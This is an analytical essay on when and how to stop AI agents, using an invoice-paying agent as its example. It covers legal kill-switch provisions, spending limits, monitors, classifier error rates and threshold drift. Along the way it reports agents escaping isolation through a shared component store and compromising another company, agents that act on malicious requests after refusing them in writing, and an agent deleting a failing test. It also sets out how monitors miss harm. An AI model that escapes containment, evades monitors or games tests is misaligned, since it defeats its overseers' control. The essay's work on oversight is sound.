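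Governments have less right than owners to stop a system without giving reasons, because much of the burden falls on other people. When the US government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it cited a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and specify the conditions for resuming service. These requirements would let a court or the public judge afterwards whether a stop had served its purpose, without delaying the stop itself.

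### Rules and standards

A trigger can state the purpose of oversight directly, as in "Pause the agent when it is likely to pay someone the firm does not owe," but two honest people could disagree about whether a given payment meets that condition. A trigger can instead set a limit, such as pausing the agent once it has sent more than $50,000 in a day, which anyone with access to the accounts can check. Lawyers call the vaguer kind a standard and the more definite kind a rule.

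In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the difference between rules and standards as one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while much of that work for a standard happens afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore tends to take more work to write and less to apply, which makes it more attractive the more often people will use it.

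The same reasoning works for a firm. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule, s the saving each time the firm applies it, and e the extra cost per case of the rule's mistakes. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

n(s − e) > F, or **n > F/(s − e)**, provided that s is greater than e.

Suppose the firm spends an extra $5,000 to study its payments and write a precise limit. Applying the limit automatically then saves $25 of the manager's time per payment. If the rule is as accurate as the manager, it pays for itself after 200 payments. If its mistakes cost an average of $15 more per payment than the manager's, it takes 500. If they cost over $25 more, the rule never pays for itself. A rule therefore suits an agent that makes thousands of similar payments, while a rare event, such as the failure of the firm's bank, is better left to a standard and a person's judgement.

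Kaplow argued that rules often seem to fit their purpose worse than standards do because people compare simple rules with complex standards, although a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. For example, the firm could pause any payment over $1,000 to an account whose details changed in the past thirty days, unless the manager has confirmed the change by phone. An auditor can check that rule as easily as a daily total, and it fits the purpose of preventing fraud much better. The objection from vagueness is therefore a good reason to write triggers as rules, but not to choose those rules without regard to purpose.

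Some triggers combine a rule with a standard. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have required a companion chatbot to stop conversing if a user made a second "credible crisis expression" within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. Software can apply the rule by counting expressions within 72 hours, but whether an expression is credible is a standard, so the precise count depends on an imprecise judgement. Any numerical threshold on a reviewer's risk score has a similar problem.

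### Events that nobody foresaw

No list of triggers will cover every way an agent can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. They set up a message board and escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

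A trigger that watched only for known messaging tools would have missed the message board. A person who knew that the agents were supposed to stay isolated could have recognised the board, or any other channel, as a reason to stop them. Unforeseen events are therefore a bigger problem for triggers based on fixed lists than for triggers based on a purpose. But software cannot apply a purpose directly. Somebody has to turn it into a measurable signal or leave the judgement to a person or a classifier, and Anthropic's figures for dangerous commands show that people and classifiers can both miss a great deal.

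Making the agent stop by default avoids the need for a complete list of triggers. Perez discusses proposals for AI chips that keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. In the same way, the invoice agent's permission to pay could expire every evening unless the manager renewed it. An event nobody had imagined would then stop the agent if it worried the manager enough to withhold renewal. As Perez points out for chips, the protection depends on who decides on renewal and on what evidence. A manager who renews out of habit provides no protection, and the agent would stop for no good reason if she were ill and could not renew.

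### Purposes that conflict

A stop can serve one purpose of oversight while undermining another. Cutting the power to an agent's server may prevent a harmful payment but also corrupt the log that would show who was responsible. A different response often avoids the conflict. For example, the harness could block the payment tool and leave the log running. The U.S. House bill similarly requires a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's numerical parameters and operating records.

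Other conflicts between the purposes of oversight remain whatever the response. Suppose the invoice agent's monitor finds signs that the finance manager is sending money to a company she secretly owns. Her payments should go through if oversight is meant to keep decisions with authorised people, but the agent should pause and alert someone else if oversight is meant to prevent harm.

Purposes do not determine a trigger until the firm has ranked or weighed them. A defender of purpose-based triggers can fairly reply that the firm has this problem in any case, and that writing down its purposes only reveals it. The firm can use the cost formula to weigh its purposes if it is willing to put a price on authority. If wrongly overriding the manager costs $2,000 in lost trust and delay, and a fraud by her would cost $100,000, the agent should pause when the probability of fraud exceeds 2,000/102,000,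 or about 2%. A firm that finds such prices artificial can rank its purposes instead, for example by ruling that nobody may approve a payment in which they have an interest.

### How laws word their triggers

Legislators face the same choices as the invoice firm, but the party applying the trigger may not want to stop. The European Union and South Korea have already enacted provisions, and the United States has several proposals. In September 2026, California's governor ordered a study of kill switches, but the order does not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The proposals under consideration at the time included making companies develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*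 (2026). By November the state had gone further and recommended giving officials the power to order a shutdown, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

| Provision | Condition for a stop | Who judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | None stated | The person assigned to oversight | Enacted; high-risk duties postponed |
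| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | The organisation using the system | Enacted; high-risk duties postponed |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | Need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill |
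| California's recommendations | Officials deem the system dangerous | State officials | Recommendation |

Both EU provisions are among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also point out that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk. The category covers safety components of regulated products and listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, so an agent that only pays a firm's suppliers probably would not qualify.

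Under Article 14, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article also requires a means of stopping the system, but it sets no trigger based on that purpose. An accompanying recital leaves the overseer to decide "if, when and how to intervene". For a person watching the system, this is much like having the right to stop it without giving reasons, so the lack of a trigger is a minor fault. The gap is more serious for an agent that works overnight unattended, because the designer of an automatic trigger has only the general purpose as guidance.

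Article 26(5) does connect the trigger to the purpose of oversight. It requires an organisation to suspend its use of a system when it has reason to consider that the system, even if used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Perez criticises this as a "self-judging trigger" because the organisation that benefits from the system decides whether the condition holds, relies on the provider's instructions, and has no independent means of discovering the risk. The wording follows the purpose closely, but the trigger may still fail because the organisation lacks the information or incentive to apply it.

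Korea's provision has an equally clear purpose and gives the judgement to a public authority. It is narrow, since it covers neither financial loss nor harm that builds up slowly. Under the same article, the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt emergency shutdown measures, so a justified request could reach a company that has no means of carrying it out.

The US bill's definition of a covered incident mixes rules and standards. One part covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, with a fixed threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other parts cover interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone has died. The last part covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not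 intend.

That last phrase is so broad that it arguably covers a programming agent that deletes a failing test to make its code appear to work. The bill limits the consequences by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident, but the trigger itself barely specifies which unintended goals matter. The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test and ended on another company's servers, so it is unclear whether it would count. If the purpose is to protect outsiders, where the harm occurred should matter more than where the incident began.

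Every year, the Secretary would have to update the bill's definitions of the companies and technology it covers, but not its definition of a covered incident. The bill's reach could therefore grow with the industry while the conditions for an order stayed as Congress first wrote them.

Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, leaves more of the detail until later. Introduced in September, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, as McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. In Kaplow's terms, this would let a technical body help turn a broad purpose into rules before an emergency, whereas California's recommended power, as reported, would leave that work to officials during one. The phrase "deem dangerous" also makes the trigger an official's opinion, which a court may find hard to review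 unless the eventual law specifies what evidence the official needs.

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Most AI rules have no binding trigger. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez counted any provision that empowered a public authority to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required the system to have a built-in capacity to halt.

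Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If they are counted as one, the proportion is seven of twenty-eight. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and some of those contain powers to suspend a system. Neither point changes the main finding much, because only three of the seven provide for halting an AI system in operation: the EU's Act, the older of Korea's two acts and Vietnam's law. The other four stop a service, a flow of information or a particular customer's use.

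Some of these narrower triggers follow their purpose closely. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are meant to control information, so a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. California's AI Transparency Act is meant to ensure that AI-generated material is labelled. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. Neither trigger would stop an agent that was emptying a bank account. A trigger derived from a purpose suits only that purpose, so a legislature that wants dangerous agents stopped has to make that a separate aim.

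Perez found only two triggers based on risk that do not depend on the regulated company's own judgement. One is Korea's power to prevent imminent harm. The other is a temporary power in Vietnam, where the authorities can request the suspension of a system if they determine that it risks causing serious harm. The Vietnamese power covers only systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, and it lasts twelve or eighteen months, depending on the sector. For newer systems, the authorities can require a suspension once a serious incident has occurred.

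This difference makes some sense, because older systems do not yet have to meet the law's other requirements. But a new system can meet all of them and still become dangerous. The authorities would then have to wait for the kind of incident they could act to prevent in an older system.

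## The signals in use and how well they track the need to stop

Most triggers use one of six kinds of signal as a proxy for harm or misplaced authority. The table shows how each might work or fail for the invoice agent.

| Signal | Why it is convenient | What it could miss | What it could wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, time or steps used | The harness can count it exactly | A small forged invoice | A busy last day of the quarter |
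| Kind of action | The harness sees which tool the agent wants before running it | Harm done with a permitted tool | Routine payments |
| Repeated errors | Tools already report their failures | A fraudulent payment that the bank accepts | Retries while the bank's website is down |
| The agent's uncertainty or request for help | The agent has already read the invoice | A forgery that the agent takes for genuine | Questions about trivial details |
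| A second model's judgement | It can take account of anything in the record | A forgery that fools both models | An unusual but genuine invoice |
| The agent's wording or modelled emotion | The agent writes text at almost every step | A harmful payment described in calm language | Confusion that the agent soon resolves |

### Limits on money, time and steps

Spending limits cap the damage even when nobody foresaw the cause. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends tracking an agent's total costs and rejecting any purchase that would exceed the budget. The invoice firm's rule is weaker because it pauses the agent only after the total has passed $50,000. If the agent has sent $49,000 and then pays a $40,000 invoice, the rule pauses it at $89,000.

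Time is harder to interpret, because a long run can mean that the agent is stuck or that it is making progress on a long task. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Users may have been giving the agent more ambitious tasks, in which case a 25-minute limit would have stopped more and more legitimate work. Counting steps instead removes the effect of the model's speed, but a high count can still mean either thing.

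### Kinds of action

A trigger can fire when the agent proposes a certain kind of action, such as deleting a file or sending money. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that checks belong before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the user. They write that a check after a payment "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers and documents on agents, of which 40 clearly described how agents get access to tools, but only six clearly described where checks occur. Developers may have unpublished checks, which this count would miss.

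Irreversibility is a good signal for preventing harm because it marks the last point at which a halt can help. It is less useful for an agent that only makes payments, because if it paused before each one, people would go back to approving requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure isn't proof of carelessness, but it is consistent with how rarely Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command.

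The firm could instead pause only payments that lack the right evidence. *Agents as Software* proposes checking, before each action, that the record contains the facts needed to justify the action and that those facts still hold. A supplier's confirmation of its bank details in March might not justify a payment in November.

### Predicting a violation from the sequence of actions

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor that tracks the kinds of action an agent takes over a whole run. It records the most sensitive data the agent has read (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve fixed rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run that reaches the violated level stays there, because actions such as sending an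 email can't be undone.

To estimate how risk develops, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, producing 357 runs. They used 285 of these to count how often a run moved from one level to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of reaching each level next depends only on the current level. From the mild level, a run had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of becoming elevated, where the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps was therefore

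0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24.

Within five steps it was 46%. The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four task types and intervenes when the probability of a violation within a set number of steps passes a threshold.

On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A simpler monitor that looked for risky tools one step at a time caught 44.7% and wrongly flagged 55.9%. A language model that judged each step without any history caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Showing it the three most recent actions raised detection to 57.9%, but also raised false alarms to 47.1%.

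These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task almost determined the outcome. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught about 97% of all violations and wrongly flagged about 12% of safe runs. Tracking what the agent did may therefore have contributed little to the monitor's success.

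The definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading private data, but cannot detect whether the agent removed that data first, so some of the violations may have been harmless. If the invoice agent's rules classed bank details as sensitive, its first genuine payment would count as a violation, because the agent would have read sensitive data and then done something irreversible over a network.

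### Repeated errors

Errors are easy to count, but in some jobs they are part of normal work. A programmer often runs a failing test on purpose to find out what is wrong. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) analysed 20 debugging runs in which 9% to 64% of actions produced an error. A trigger that paused the agent after a few errors would have interrupted a lot of ordinary debugging.

In an earlier study, Modgil tested a narrower rule that fires when an agent issues the same command three times within five actions and at least two actions fail. This is better evidence that the agent is stuck, but an agent that changes one character each time would escape the rule. Neither rule would detect a forged invoice, since the payment goes through without an error.

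### Wording and modelled emotion

The earlier study, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), asked which kind of trigger best matched people's judgements about when to interrupt a programming agent. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for agents to repair. Modgil used a program that modelled emotion with 18 numbers between 0 and 1, such as frustration and confusion. After each action, eight rules updated the numbers to represent how a human developer might feel in the agent's place. Modgil tested four families of trigger:

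- **State thresholds** fire when a modelled emotion is high, for example when frustration reaches 0.7.
- **Combined patterns** use emotions together with recent events, such as the repeated command above or a sharp rise in negative emotion over three actions.
- **Wording rules** search the agent's written reasoning for signs of hedging, going in circles or a worsening tone.
- **Model judges** are language models that decide at each action whether someone should intervene.

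Modgil set the thresholds beforehand and did not tune them. None of the four families matched the human judgements well. The state thresholds failed most clearly. In five runs of 28 to 59 actions, modelled frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it until the end. Individual state triggers fired on 39–83% of all actions. A trigger that keeps firing for most of a run may indicate that the agent is struggling, but it doesn't identify when to step in.

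Modgil first attributed this to agents accumulating frustration without recovering, but withdrew that explanation in an erratum in the second version. Frustration was supposed to fade with time, but it never did because the software had recorded zero seconds between actions. None of the eight rules could lower an emotion either. The agents used language that suggested recovery in 21 of 218 steps, but the instrument could not register it. The firing rates are still correct, but they came from a faulty instrument and are little evidence of how agents behave.

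The follow-up study corrected the timing, so that frustration halved every 150 seconds, but found another problem. The trigger depended on how quickly the agent acted. When actions came a second or less apart, it was a constant alarm in all 20 runs. When they came a minute apart, frustration reached the threshold in only one run, and at longer intervals it never did. The same behaviour could therefore set off a constant alarm in a fast agent and none in a slow one. If the invoice agent had to wait ten minutes for each approval, a trigger of this kind would probably never fire.

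Modgil found that measuring change per action, rather than per second, removed this dependence on speed. Another remedy was to fire the alarm only when frustration rose past 0.7, and not again until it had fallen below 0.5. This reduced alarms to between zero and three per run. But on the one run with human labels, the alarm matched none of the actions that at least two people had flagged.

An agent's words can also misrepresent what it will do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a malicious request in writing, then went on to inspect files or make changes that served it. The refusals were sincere enough, but the harness treated them as ordinary text and started another cycle. A trigger that treated a refusal as a sign of safety would miss the danger, whereas one that ended the run at the first refusal would stop the agent before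 it acted on the request.

### A second model's judgement

A second model can consider context that a simple rule doesn't use, but it may not reliably identify when to intervene. In Modgil's first study, GPT-5.4-mini never recommended intervening in the 56-action run. GPT-5.4 flagged at most 4% of actions for any one type of intervention when it saw only the three previous thoughts, and 14–32% when it saw the whole run so far. The highest F1 score in the main results was 0.22, for Claude. An earlier attempt with the same settings scored 0.55, so these scores are too unstable to rank the models.

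Models seem to do better on a narrower question, such as whether the user authorised an action. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, according to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's figures. Its first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the actions that needed stopping, compared with the 17% already mentioned for the full classifier. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

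The classifier did worse in the independent test on ambiguous tasks, and unchecked file edits explain only part of this. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, among the actions that did reach the classifier, it missed about 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked about 32% of those it should have allowed. Unclear instructions make it hard to tell what the user authorised, so a firm that wants to rely on such a classifier should first make its instructions precise.

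Acting on an accurate warning can lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read. On one set of questions, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while an agent built on GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70%.

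A simple formula explains how this can happen. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent would fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when **p > d/(r + d)**. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, so it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention did help a little, by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

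Vasudev and colleagues studied attempts to steer an agent that kept running, so their figures don't show what happens when a person takes over after a pause. But a firm could apply the same formula to its own pauses. A pilot of about 50 tasks, each run with and without the trigger, would give a rough estimate of r and d, which depend on both the signal's accuracy and how the agent responds to interruption.

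### When users interrupt and when the agent asks

Users' own interruptions might seem a good guide to when an agent should stop. Anthropic analysed 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and 500,000 completed stretches of work, using Claude to classify the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
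| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Preventing harm is not a listed reason for interrupting, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. A trigger trained to imitate these users would mostly learn to stop an agent that was slow or lacked information. It could therefore be useful for correcting errors but poor at catching fraud. The 17% of interruptions for slow or excessive work gives some support to limits on time and steps.

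Claude's own stops also serve several purposes. Requests for missing credentials are hardly a safeguard, since the agent cannot continue without them. Requests for approval come closest to keeping decisions with authorised people, but they make up only about one in nine of these stops.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it has some sense of when it is uncertain. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The counts also leave out the most important failures, when Claude should have asked but carried on.

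### The theory of asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows under what conditions an agent can learn when to ask for help. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. For the invoice agent, each round is an invoice and the mentor is the finance manager. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm.

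Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the probability of avoiding it altogether is the product of these. Small risks therefore add up quickly. If every payment is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 payments without a catastrophe is only about 37%. The agent's *regret* is the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

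R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T),

where mₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the mentor chooses the action, and aₜ is the probability if the agent does.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks towards zero, in some cases the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent asks too rarely to cover them all, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk of catastrophe, but the agent guesses often enough to make one nearly certain.

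The agent can succeed under two further assumptions:

- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known set of policies simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to master when mistakes are not catastrophic.
- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed number L.

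The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor, asking her at random times to check its progress. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. For example, before paying an invoice, the agent would look for a similar one that the manager had paid and ask her if there was none. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

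This may take a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of situations. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the limit for a million invoices is about 100,000 questions if one number describes each invoice, and about 720,000 if ten numbers do. At 720,000 questions, the manager would handle most of the invoices herself.

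A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well. This matters because an agent could avoid every forged invoice by never paying anyone. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions still grows almost as fast as the number of rounds, and that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, though no such measure exists.

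Forgery is a problem for the second assumption in particular. A fraudster tries to make an invoice as similar as possible to a genuine one, perhaps changing only the account number, so two nearly identical invoices can require opposite actions. The firm could treat any change in bank details as a large distance, but it would have to know in advance that this detail mattered.

The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's judgment. If the manager would pay the forged invoice, an agent that imitates her perfectly will pay it too. The theory also assumes that the agent follows the algorithm, but an agent trained on reward may learn to influence when it asks for help. The most useful lesson for a designer is therefore the general principle that unfamiliarity can be a reason to stop even when the agent is confident and nothing has gone wrong.

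### Whether there is a right moment to stop

Modgil's first study raises the possibility that none of these signals could identify the right moment to intervene because there isn't one. Three trained people read the same 56-action run and marked where they would ask the agent to pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what was confusing it. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions respectively. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two.

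Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It compares the disagreement observed, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ = 1 − 0.2738/0.2874 ≈ **0.047**.

Researchers usually want an agreement score of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Modgil concludes that the timing of interventions is too subjective for one person's labels to serve as the correct answer.

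That conclusion about labels is reasonable, but there is little evidence for a broader one. Modgil had people label only one run. The measure also counts two people as disagreeing if one flags action 41 and the other flags action 42, although stopping at either might have worked equally well. People and detectors broadly agreed that the trouble was around actions 29 to 50.

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. People were to choose "pause" if the run looked problematic, for example because the agent was about to repeat a failing strategy or do something destructive, and interventions were meant to be rare. But the instructions didn't include the purpose of an intervention. Among people following them honestly, one who wanted to save computing time might stop the agent as soon as it began repeating itself, while one who cared only about the final result might never stop it,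 since the agent eventually fixed the fault.

This fits the case for purpose-based triggers, but it doesn't prove that a clearer purpose would have produced agreement. One person first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, then redid the work after receiving clearer instructions about how often to intervene, but not why. Agreement was still poor afterward. A better test would give several groups the same runs but a different stated purpose for each group. If people agreed within each group but the groups chose different moments, the missing purpose would explain the original disagreement. If people still disagreed within each group, the timing would be hard to judge even with a stated purpose.

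For some purposes, a firm only needs to stop its agent before a deadline. To prevent a fraudulent payment, for example, it can stop the agent at any point before the instruction reaches the bank. Reviewers may disagree about which action should have triggered the stop and all be right, as long as each chose one before the payment. The firm can therefore test a trigger by whether it fires before the harm and how often it fires when there is none, without having to identify a single best moment to stop.

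## How a trigger drifts from its aim without anyone cheating

A trigger that fires before the harm today may not next year, even if nobody tampers with it. The best-known explanation is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once someone relies on it to control events.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms. One involves an opponent who manipulates the measure. The other three (regressional, extremal and causal) can affect a trigger without an opponent.

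### Signals that are partly noise

A risk score reflects both how dangerous an action is and accidents such as a smudged scan or an oddly worded invoice. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + noise, where M is the score and G is what the overseer cares about, in this case the danger. The *regressional* form of Goodhart's law arises because selecting high scores also selects cases where the noise happened to be high.

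Suppose danger and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If a reading is m units above average, the expected danger above average is

m × (variance of danger)/(variance of danger + variance of noise) = m × 1/(1 + 1) = **m/2**.

A reading four units above average therefore implies, on average, only two units of danger. A firm that treats the reading as the actual level of danger will stop its agent too often. The firm can correct this by setting the threshold at four when it wants to stop at two, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to beat. But that threshold becomes too low if the noise grows. If the firm takes on suppliers whose invoices the monitor reads less reliably, and the noise variance doubles, a reading of four implies only 1.3 units of danger.

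Halving the reading also works only if very large errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose one scan in a thousand is unreadable and adds eight units to the reading. A reading of four still implies about two units of danger, but a reading of eight almost always comes from an unreadable scan and implies only average danger. The firm would then do better to stop payments with a reading of four than those with a reading of eight.

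### Readings outside the usual range

In the *extremal* form, the signal stops predicting danger at unusual values. The invoice firm might have chosen its $50,000 limit after studying days when the agent sent between $5,000 and $40,000 and finding more fraud on days with higher totals. That pattern may not hold at $63,000, because totals that high mostly occur at the end of a quarter, when many genuine invoices fall due.

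Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. The firm may have fitted too simple a pattern to a narrow range of data, or a different process may take over beyond some point. They illustrate the second reason with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle. Triggers are especially prone to these failures because firms usually set thresholds at rare readings, where they have the fewest past cases to learn from.

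### Changes that remove the signal but not the danger

The *causal* form occurs when someone changes the signal, or something that connects it to the danger, without changing the danger itself. Suppose forged invoices often misspell the supplier's name, so a firm pauses its agent whenever it finds a misspelling. If the firm later installs scanning software that corrects spelling, the trigger stops firing even though forged invoices keep arriving.

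The firm may have been right about misspellings. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this form can occur even when someone understands the original relationship, because the intervention changes that relationship. A developer with an accurate model of wind speeds can still go wrong by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

### Longer tasks and rising thresholds

A trigger can also drift when its signal is as accurate as ever but the tasks get longer. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and any flag halts the run. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless runs it halts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps:

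- 20 steps: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%;
- 200 steps: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The true figures may be lower if errors cluster, for example because the monitor repeatedly flags the same unusual supplier within one run.

Even much lower error rates add up over a long run. If every block by Claude Code's classifier ended the run, its 0.4% rate of false blocks would end about 55% of harmless runs with 200 checked actions. Anthropic cites this risk to long tasks as a reason for letting the agent try another approach. But the rule that hands control to the user after twenty total blocks also depends on length, since a session would average twenty false blocks over 5,000 checked actions. The limit of three blocks in a row depends much less on length, because three false blocks in succession would be extremely rare if they were independent.

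People who see most of their long runs halted by false alarms will want to raise the threshold. To bring the share of halted 200-step runs back down to 18%, they would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1% per step. How many more harmful steps the monitor would then miss depends on how well it separates them from harmless ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, and harmful steps score three units higher on average. Raising the threshold this far would increase the share of harmful steps the monitor misses from 25% to 54%.

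Under the cost formula, longer runs alone don't justify a higher threshold. A long run has more false alarms but also more opportunities for harm, so each alarm is as likely to be right as before. A higher threshold makes sense only if a false stop has become more disruptive, perhaps because restarting a long run wastes hours of work.

Threshold creep results from many small adjustments like this, each of which may look reasonable. Requests to loosen a trigger will tend to outnumber requests to tighten it, because people complain immediately about a false stop but may never complain about a missed one. Claude Code users can loosen their triggers by writing rules that let certain commands run without approval. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some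 rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. Auto mode now sets these broad rules aside.

People may write such rules without having decided to trust the agent. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that these choices relieve fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

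### New models, tools and work

A firm can replace almost everything a trigger watches without changing the trigger itself. Suppose the invoice agent's old model tended to write "I'm not certain" before a mistake, and the trigger searches for phrases like that. A new model that writes more confidently could make the same mistakes without setting it off. A faster model could also make Modgil's trigger based on modelled frustration go from almost never firing to firing constantly.

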